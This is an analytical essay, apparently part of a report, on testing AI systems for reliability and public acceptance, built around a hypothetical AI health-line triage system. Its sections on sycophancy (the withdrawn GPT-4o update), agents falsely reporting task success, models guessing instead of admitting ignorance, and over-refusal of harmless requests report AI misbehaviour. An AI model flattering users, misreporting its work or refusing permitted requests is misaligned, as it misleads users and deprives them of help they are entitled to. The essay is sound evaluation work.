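At a thousand tests a second, this would take over 70 million years. The number of tests is 500 million times what the failure-free test needs, because the inequality doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and might lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

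RoMA can use a thousand copies per picture only because it assumes that the scores follow a normal curve. On that curve, an event with a probability of one in a billion is six standard deviations from the mean, and a thousand samples rarely include anything beyond three and a half. The check in step 3 can therefore confirm the curve's shape only in the range the samples cover, which doesn't extend to the rare failures. The assumption was also usually false before the transformation, when fewer than 13% of Levy and Katz's 10,000 pictures gave normally distributed scores. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result in 82% to 90% of cases.

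*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) provides the best evidence for RoMA by comparing its estimates with exact calculations. On six small networks, the estimates were within 1 percentage point of the exact values. But those networks failed on between 11% and 95% of altered inputs, and for a limit of one in a billion, an error of 1 point is ten million times the limit. The study also tested language models with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When the testers introduced typing errors, the scores did not follow a normal curve even after the transformation, although for one model the estimate was still only 0.2 points off.

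For such cases, Levy and Perl advise narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit the mathematical assumptions, for instance by testing synonyms instead of typing errors. The certificate would have to list the kinds of input it leaves out. In this example, it would not cover typing errors, which people will still make.

Finally, the limit is a rate per hour, but the tools measure a rate per input. A car's camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every misclassification counted as a failure and all were independent, the limit per picture would be about one in a hundred trillion. But glare can cause many misclassifications in a row, and one misclassified picture among hundreds of correct ones may not matter. Converting between the rate per picture and the rate per hour therefore requires a model of how the whole car behaves, which neither tool provides.

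These objections don't undermine Stage One. An authority could publish a failure limit and a range of inputs, then have testers count failures in the ordinary way. This would work for limits down to perhaps one in 10,000, which takes about 46,000 failure-free cases to confirm. RoMA is still useful for finding weak spots. In Levy and Katz's experiment, altered pictures of cats led to confident mistakes almost five times as often as altered pictures of trucks.

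### When conditions change

Even a perfect test applies only to the system's operating conditions. Pan and colleagues want these to cover the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system relies on, and foreseeable changes and attacks. For the health line, the conditions would include the languages callers speak, the quality of the phone connection, and whether people call for themselves or for someone else.

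The system can exceed its limit without any change to the software if the mix of callers changes. When native speakers make up 90% of emergencies, Levy and Perl's weighted sum gives an overall miss rate of 0.9 × 2.2% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 3%. If the line took on a new district and other callers made up 40% of emergencies, the rate would be 0.6 × 2.2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 5.3%. The managers could therefore approve the system on the condition that the approval lapses if non-native speakers make up more than about a third of emergencies.

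Recorded calls also differ from future ones because the callers were talking to a nurse. Callers may describe their symptoms more briefly to a machine, or give up sooner. Simulated tests also differ from real use. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a robot arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, until tests on physical hardware exposed limitations.

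Testers can't wait for every unusual condition to turn up. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers run the system far more often than in normal use, feed it corrupted or misleading inputs, or make its tools fail. For the health line, testers could add background noise to recordings or cut them off halfway. Such tests show how the system fails, but they overstate how often it will fail unless testers weight each condition by how common it is.

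The formulas above also assume that cases are independent, but real failures often come in clusters. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 times that self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Once the researchers corrected for this, they could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement over time from no change. If misses on the health line were equally clustered, perhaps because of a heatwave or a faulty phone exchange, the managers would need about twice as many emergencies in their test, spread over several months.

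Most industry-specific safety rules already require manufacturers to retest and recertify a system when they change it, as the National Academies note. When a supplier updates software every few weeks, the managers need a test that is practical to repeat that often.

### Repeated runs and different wording

Language models are harder to test because the same model can give different answers to the same input. This variation matters most for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software. Researchers now report three figures: the average success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in k attempts, and the share it completes in all k.

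The last figure can be far below the average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. It checked the resulting database records as well as the agent's message, since an agent can report success after updating the wrong record.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
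|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points in average success and by 30 points in dependable success. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration of only its best attempts would be very misleading. On the 25 banking tasks in *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model completed 19 at least once in eight attempts but none every time. A Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and six of those every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed on all three attempts rather than at least one.

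Small changes of wording can also alter the result. Levy and Perl cite a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after minor changes in phrasing or format. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five rewordings of each task, then divided each tested model's accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the originals. Most of the 15 models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse on rewordings. However, the ratio is still 1 if a new wording makes the system fail on ten calls it used to get right and succeed on ten it used to get wrong. The health line should therefore also count how often the verdict on a call changes when the caller's words change, for example from "my chest hurts" to "there's a weight on my chest".

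The managers should still compare the average miss rate with their limit, since most callers have one emergency and call once. The yearly number of missed emergencies is the same whether the system misses the same calls every time or misses calls at random, but the two cases have different remedies. If the misses were random, the line could run the system twice on every call and treat the call as an emergency if either run flagged it. The miss rate would fall to 0.03 × 0.03, or about 0.1%, but there would be more false alarms.

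If the system misses the same calls every time, running it a second time will not catch them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks, found that on one of its three classes of task, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. The health line can check whether its system fails this way by running the missed calls again. Any calls that the system misses every time would have to go to a nurse, which is possible only if the managers can find a way to recognise them in advance.

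## Finding out what users accept, and when they accept too much

A system that stays within its risk limit in tests can still fail once people work with it. Nurses on the health line might ignore its verdicts, in which case the line gains nothing, or they might follow them without really listening to the caller, so that nobody catches the system's mistakes. The managers need to know whether people will use the system and how they will use it, but most research on acceptance deals only with the first question.

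### What acceptance models measure

Fred Davis, a researcher in information systems, developed the technology acceptance model in the 1980s. It explains people's use of a computer program by two beliefs: that the program would improve their performance at work, and that it would take little effort to use. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989), Davis tested questionnaires for both beliefs on 152 users of four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with the use people reported in one study and at 0.85 with the use they predicted in another. The correlations for ease of use were lower, at 0.45 and 0.59, which suggests that people will put up with an awkward program if it helps them.

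In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and two colleagues merged this model with seven others into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). It adds social influence (whether people who matter to the user think they should use the system) and practical support such as training. UTAUT explained about 70% of the variation in employees' intention to use new software, compared with 17% to 53% for the eight earlier models.

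Neither model includes a measure of whether the system is right. A nurse who wrongly believes that the AI system improves her work will still give it a high score for perceived usefulness. High intention to use could even be a warning sign, for instance if nurses plan to use the system for calls outside its operating conditions.

Some surveys deliberately exclude reliability from the question. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 American adults about chatbots and robots in homes and hospitals, such as one that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls. They told participants to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human. This is a sensible way to bring out other objections, but the ratings apply only to agents that meet that standard. Ratings also depended on the exact question,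 and on a scale from 0 to 1 they averaged 0.20 higher when participants were asked how glad they were that a service existed for others than when they were asked how willing they were to seek it out themselves.

Actual use is no better a sign of trust. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

### Calibrated reliance

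John Lee and Katrina See offered a better target in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much will fail to check it when it is wrong, and those who trust it too little will reject it when it is right. Trust has to match the system's ability case by case as well as on average, so calibrated reliance means relying on the system when it is likely to be right and checking it otherwise.

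The share of verdicts that users overrule is therefore a poor measure. Suppose the health line's system gets 50 of 1,000 calls wrong and the nurses overrule 50 verdicts. If they overrule the 50 wrong ones, no mistakes remain, but if they overrule 50 correct ones, there are 100 mistakes, twice as many as without the nurses.

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports the best-known experiments on people rejecting a good system. In several of them, participants and a statistical model both used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first saw the model make predictions, including wrong ones. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or on a human's. Participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better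 than the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than the model's.

In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's predictions. These participants were much more likely to choose the model than those who could not adjust it, and the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. An organisation can therefore make staff much more willing to use a model by giving them a little control over its predictions.

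People don't always start out averse to algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings may be compatible, because participants in the 2019 study had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. On the health line, nurses might welcome the system in its first week and turn against it after its first bad miss, even though its miss rate had not changed.

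Under-reliance also occurs among experts. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for a set of difficult cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Access made little difference even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

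### Whether people catch the system's mistakes

Many people want a human to check an AI system's decisions, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. How much safety this check adds depends on how often the human notices an error.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this by having 27 radiologists classify breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong.

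| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital would not buy a tool with an error rate of 30%, but a more accurate tool wouldn't necessarily reduce the problem, since readers would have less reason to doubt it.

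These figures greatly affect plans for the health line. The AI system misses 60 emergencies a year. Suppose a nurse listened to every call that the system labelled routine. If she missed 5% of these emergencies, as nurses now do, 3 of the 60 would still be missed. If she saw the system's label first and did as badly as the very experienced radiologists, about 33 would be missed, or 48 if she did as badly as the inexperienced ones. The figure of 3 is also optimistic because the calls the system gets wrong are probably harder than average for nurses too.

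Mistakes are also harder to catch when they are rare. Only about one in 3,000 calls labelled routine would be a missed emergency, so a nurse who has heard a thousand harmless calls in a row has good reason to expect another. In an experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

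Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI, probably because they could tell when to overrule it. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. This is a problem for the usual argument for human checking, because organisations often introduce AI precisely where it outperforms staff.

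Members of the public have a further difficulty because they have to describe the problem as well as judge the answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it. Participants used one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35% and were no better than the control group at deciding what to do. Testing the models alone would have missed this failure. The models were from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions.

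Design can reduce over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues made people think before following an AI system's advice, for example by having them make their own decision before seeing it. This reduced over-reliance more than showing them explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a manager choosing by satisfaction score would have rejected the most effective designs.

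### When a chatbot learns to please

A nurse can compare the system's verdict with what the caller said, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has much less to check the answer against and may judge it mainly by its tone. Training the model on such judgments creates a problem for reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that human raters prefer answers that agree with them.

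OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model for this reason. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began a full rollback three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal,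 which had been limiting flattery.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to treat behavioural faults, such as flattery and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and when user trials look good.

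This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a controlled experiment at Oxford on a closely related question. The researchers had the chatbot replies in real conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original on questions with checkable answers.

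The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average effect also depended on what the user added to the question:

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
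| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points, but these averages are a safer guide to the typical effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but the average effect was still 7 points after correcting for length. The researchers also trained three of the original models in the same way on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. So the warmth itself was probably responsible.

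The experiment used models from 2024 and fairly simple training, so the size of the effect in current products could be quite different. It also measured warmth rather than satisfaction. Still, the result is worrying for the health line, because the warm models' accuracy fell most when users were sad or mistaken, and a frightened caller who insists that it's only indigestion may be both. Ordinary benchmarks would barely detect the problem because they don't include sad or mistaken users.

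### Why models guess

Chatbots also state falsehoods when nobody has flattered or misled them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an analysis from OpenAI, traces part of the problem to the first stage of training. Some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The analysis predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's version for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong birthdays for one of the researchers.

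Most benchmarks discourage models from saying that they don't know. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want a high ranking therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and put the penalty in the instructions. To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, a benchmark subtracts t/(1 − t) points per mistake. With p as the model's probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

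p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0, the score for "I don't know", exactly when p is greater than t. For a confidence target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure then expects

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and should abstain. With no penalty it expects +0.6 and should guess. Some school examinations already work this way.

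Sources disagree somewhat about how far this could go. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be right about every possible input, and infers that developers can manage false answers but not eliminate them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* replies that a program with a database and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be true, since a program that is allowed to abstain doesn't have to be right about everything, though one that abstained this often wouldn't be much use.

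The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models guess, using *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, so a model that always guesses and never gives a partial answer would score 100%. OpenAI cut its rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's results show that developers can change this behaviour quickly, and in both directions.

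A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. One of the lowest belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The benchmark's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, takes knowledge into account, but it also builds in a penalty of 1 point. The published figures allow a rough calculation of how other penalties would change the ranking:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | With 1 point (published) | With 3 points |
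|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 79 | 67 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17.3% | 65 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 58 | 54 | 44 |

Without a penalty for mistakes, Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 7 points. When each mistake loses 3 points, Opus trails Carbon by about 31, and Carbon draws level with Claude Fable 5.2, which has far more knowledge. The models might have abstained more often if the instructions had announced the higher penalty, which is why the researchers at OpenAI want instructions to state it. But somebody choosing a model can't rely on a ranking without knowing how it penalizes mistakes.

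*Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect its real harm, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the use. An organisation that deploys a system for one purpose doesn't have this problem. Suppose the health line's managers decide that a missed emergency is as bad as 199 calls passed to a nurse for nothing. The system should then pass on every call with more than a 1 in 200 chance of being an emergency. Since 1 in 100 calls is an emergency, this includes any call the system has learned nothing useful about.

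This works only if the system's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about one in 200 of the calls it rates at 0.5% are emergencies. The managers have to test that separately. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were accurate after the first stage of training but less accurate after reinforcement learning.

### Refusing harmless requests

Abstaining also makes a system less useful. A program that declined every question would be useless, yet its net score on Artificial Analysis' benchmark would be 0. The best models scored only slightly higher when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the first version in November 2025.

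Models also refuse harmless questions because the wording resembles a harmful request. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 250 harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 similar ones that a model should refuse. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the harmless ones outright. *OR-Bench* (2024), a much larger test, found that models that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. These models are old, and current refusal rates may be much lower. Testing harmless and harmful requests together is still useful, because a developer can't do well on both by making the model more cautious overall.

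On a medical advice line, a needless refusal can be dangerous. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is too much for a toddler may be trying to prevent an overdose or may have just discovered one. If the system refuses to discuss overdoses, the parent loses time and may get a worse answer elsewhere. Passing the call to a nurse is better, but if the system passes on too many harmless calls, people with real emergencies will wait longer.

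### How far to follow users' preferences

Developers have good reasons to give users what they want. Adults are entitled to decide what help they need and in what tone, and they usually know their own purposes better than the developer. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o episode that a single default personality can't suit everybody. People also won't use a system they dislike, so it can't help them.

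Users also notice faults that tests miss. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability in November 2026, but *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review published that month, reported that most reactions were negative. It also reported that the model was very good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of other people's comments, but a developer who dismissed such complaints because the scores were high would be making the opposite mistake to the one made with GPT-4o.

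The argument from autonomy is weaker when the user can't tell whether an answer is right. A caller who is told that her chest pain is nothing to worry about may give the advice five stars because she is relieved. She presumably also wants the advice to be true, and would change her rating if she learned that it wasn't. If the advice is wrong, following her rating would go against her own wishes. A user's rating also leaves out other people the answer affects, such as a partner whom a flattering chatbot has encouraged the user to leave.

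It therefore seems reasonable to follow users on matters they can judge, such as length, tone and whether the answer dealt with their question, and to check accuracy independently. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that a change of tone alone made answers less accurate, so any change that users ask for, however superficial, should go through the accuracy tests again.

### What to measure besides satisfaction

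The health line should still ask nurses and callers whether they are satisfied, since nurses who hate the system will work around it. A questionnaire on perceived reliability, such as the one *The System Hallucination Scale* proposes, could show which errors bother them, but not how many errors they didn't notice.

The managers need a trial with recorded calls whose outcomes they know. They could compare nurses alone, the system alone, and nurses using the system, and count missed emergencies for each language group. When nurses use the system, the managers should record separately how often the nurses correct a wrong verdict and how often they overrule a right one. If the trial includes 60 emergencies that the system misses and the nurses catch 27, the catch rate is 45%, with a 95% range of roughly 33% to 58%. Nurses would probably catch a smaller share in real use, because a trial with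 so many mistakes keeps people alert. Mixing the 60 into several weeks of ordinary calls would give a more realistic estimate, but would take more of the nurses' time.

The trial should also vary how the caller behaves. Actors could read the same symptoms calmly, in tears, or while insisting on a harmless explanation, and the managers could check whether the verdict changes. Someone should then ask the callers what they understood and what they would do next, because in Bean and colleagues' experiment the software's good medical knowledge did not lead its users to good decisions.

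Finally, the managers should count wrong verdicts, handovers to a nurse and needless refusals separately, and measure how long callers wait. They could adopt the rule OpenAI set itself after withdrawing its update, and block the launch if there is a serious fault in any of these, however much people enjoyed the trial.

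## Measuring what the public finds acceptable

Anyone in the region might one day need to call the health line, but a trial with nurses and callers leaves out most of these people, so the managers also want to know what the wider public would accept. They can start with opinion polls, though many cover only attitudes to AI in general.

### General attitudes

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five recent US surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all five. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021 the ratio of mainly concerned to mainly excited adults was only about two to one, though Pew worded the question slightly differently.

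The size of the gap depends partly on the answer choices. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, instead gives people a choice between more harm and more good in their daily lives. In that poll, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, so the positive share was almost four times Pew's. Some of the difference must come from the questions, since Pew's is about feelings and Quinnipiac's is about expected effects.

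The same poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Almost half of them were only "somewhat" concerned, an answer that the words "could potentially" make easy to give. The results about AI companies are more useful to a deployer. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The managers of a public health line might therefore gain more from an outside test of their system than from the supplier's assurances.

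None of this shows whether people would accept AI on a health line. Pew asked the same 3,488 people about healthcare, and 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Yet people were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work if a human reviewed it. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. A health line that used AI to translate between callers and nurses might meet much less resistance than one that used it to sort calls. A general question can't measure this difference, because each respondent has to guess which AI the question is about.

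### Asking about specific uses

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,100 Germans about 71 short statements, such as "AI carries out medical diagnoses". Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, and the researchers converted the ratings to scales from −100% to +100%. The average rating for overall value was −20%, with statements ranging from −66% (criminals misuse AI) to +24% (AI improves our health).

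Two ratings were enough to predict the third almost perfectly. With each rating expressed as a number from −1 to 1, the fitted formula is

value ≈ 0.012 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit + 0.138 × risk × benefit

For the average risk of 0.347 and the average benefit of −0.052, the formula gives a value of −0.195, close to the actual average of −0.197. Near those averages, a statement that people rate 10 points more beneficial has a value about 7 points higher, and one they rate 10 points less risky has a value about 5 points higher, so benefit counted for more than risk. The perceived likelihood of a development made no clear difference.

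The formula explains 96.5% of the variation between statements, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the formula predicts averages, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between people. Many of the statements also describe outcomes instead of decisions. For example, "AI improves our health" is not something anyone can deploy, and it would be odd to call it harmful.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about uses of AI that people or organisations can choose. Each participant considered 12 of 100 uses. For each use, they ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability) and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The researchers predicted each use's average rating from a model fitted to the other 99. The predictions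 explained 91.4% of the variation between uses when the model included all five qualities, and 69.6% when it included only risk and benefit.

Using AI to answer social invitations and using it to make a dating profile more attractive each seemed risky to about a fifth of participants and beneficial to roughly half. But 84% called the improved profile dishonest, compared with 29% for the automatic replies, and the profile scored lower for acceptability (3.2 against 4.4).

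One of the 100 uses is close to the health line: sorting patients in hospital emergency departments. It scored 3.75, just on the unacceptable side of the neutral 4. In all, 68% of participants called it risky, 39% beneficial, 11% dishonest and 38% unnatural, and 46% thought it reduced accountability. The model for uses by organisations gives

5.92 − 1.64 × 0.68 + 1.05 × 0.39 − 2.27 × 0.11 − 2.62 × 0.38 − 0.99 × 0.46 ≈ 3.5

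If nobody thought that the system reduced accountability, the prediction would rise by 0.46, to almost 4. This suggests that naming a person who is accountable for each missed emergency might help about as much as a large fall in perceived risk. But the model only describes how opinions go together, so it can't show what would change them.

The result could also be circular, since people who dislike a use may tick every bad quality on the list. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot but is a more cautious guide to their importance than 91.4%.

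### Whether people agree with the law's risk classes

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the public sorts them in the same way, using a survey of 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. The study covered 48 systems, of which the Act bans 10, regulates 26 as high-risk and leaves 12 largely alone. Each participant saw four systems. For each one, they rated the risk to 13 rights and values (such as health, equality and democracy) from 0 to 6, and chose whether to ban it, regulate it "in some way" or leave it unregulated.

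Participants barely distinguished between the classes. They saw moderate risk in all of them, and the average ratings of banned and minimal-risk systems differed by less than one point on every right and value. Most wanted to regulate all 48 systems, including one that summarises books. Even for the most unpopular of the banned systems, only about one person in four wanted a ban.

The result may mean that people want minimum rules for all AI, as Lima and colleagues suggest. But "regulated in some way" could mean anything from a warning label to a strict licence, so undecided people may have chosen it, much as they choose Pew's middle answer. The descriptions were also only one line long, and Lima and colleagues suggest that participants may have pictured several different applications and judged cautiously. For the health line, the safest conclusion is that a favourable legal classification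 won't reassure the public, who may not know about it or agree with it.

### Why people disagree about the same use

Averages don't show whether people object to a system because they expect it to fail or because they think a machine shouldn't do the job. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 197 Americans for their reasons. Each participant considered five uses of AI, either in personal health or in jobs that humans now do, and said whether someone should develop each system, why, and what would change their mind.

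About 93% supported an AI system that plans healthier meals, 67% one that gives medical advice before a consultation, and 38% an AI primary school teacher. Most people reasoned from costs and benefits, especially about the popular uses. Those who reasoned from a rule, such as that children need human contact to learn, were more likely to oppose the use. In the explanations about the AI teacher, 30% contained such a rule.

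Better test results might win over some opponents of AI in personal health, where 53% of answers about what would change people's minds mentioned how well the system works. For jobs, answers mentioned effects on society (45%) slightly more often than performance (43%). A drop in the miss rate from 3% to 2% won't change the mind of somebody who objects that the health line will put nurses out of work. The percentages of answers are approximate, since a language model classified them and its labels for effects on society matched those of human readers only moderately well.

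### Where experts and the public differ

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) put the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts in a companion study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*.

| Average rating (−100% to +100%) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | +25% | +13% |
| Risk | +19% | +35% |
| Benefit | +15% | −5% |
| Overall value | −4% | −20% |

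The experts were far from enthusiastic, but they saw more benefit and less risk than the public did. Benefit had about three times as much influence as risk on the experts' overall verdicts, and about twice as much on the public's. An expert and a member of the public who agreed on a system's risks and benefits could therefore still disagree about whether it was a good thing.

The gap is wide in the United States too. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual report on AI, 84% of American AI experts and 44% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. For schools, the figures are 61% and 24%.

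Ignorance doesn't explain all of this, and different kinds of knowledge evidently move opinion in different directions. Some studies in the review by Brauner and colleagues find that people who know more about AI trust it more. But another found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks, and research on nanotechnology and nuclear waste traced much of the gap between experts and the public to values. Mun and colleagues found that frequent users of generative AI were more accepting of AI, while people who understood AI ethics better were less accepting.

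People's interests also affect what they find acceptable. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted work without consent. Of 76 people who research or develop AI, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of 212 members of the public. Technical knowledge has little bearing on this question. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may gain financially from easier access to data, while many other people fear for their jobs.

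These comparisons also have sampling problems. Brauner and colleagues' experts were mostly men, with a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was about half women, with a median age of 51. Part of the apparent gap between experts and the public could therefore reflect age and gender rather than expertise. Researchers also recruited both expert groups largely through their own contacts and mailing lists.

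### How far to trust the answers

Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join can be misleading. In one such poll, one in five Americans under 30 endorsed the claim that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to randomly recruited people, only 3% did. Most of the studies of specific uses recruited from commercial online panels, which are closer to polls that anyone can join, so they are better evidence of which uses people prefer than of the exact share who accept any one use.

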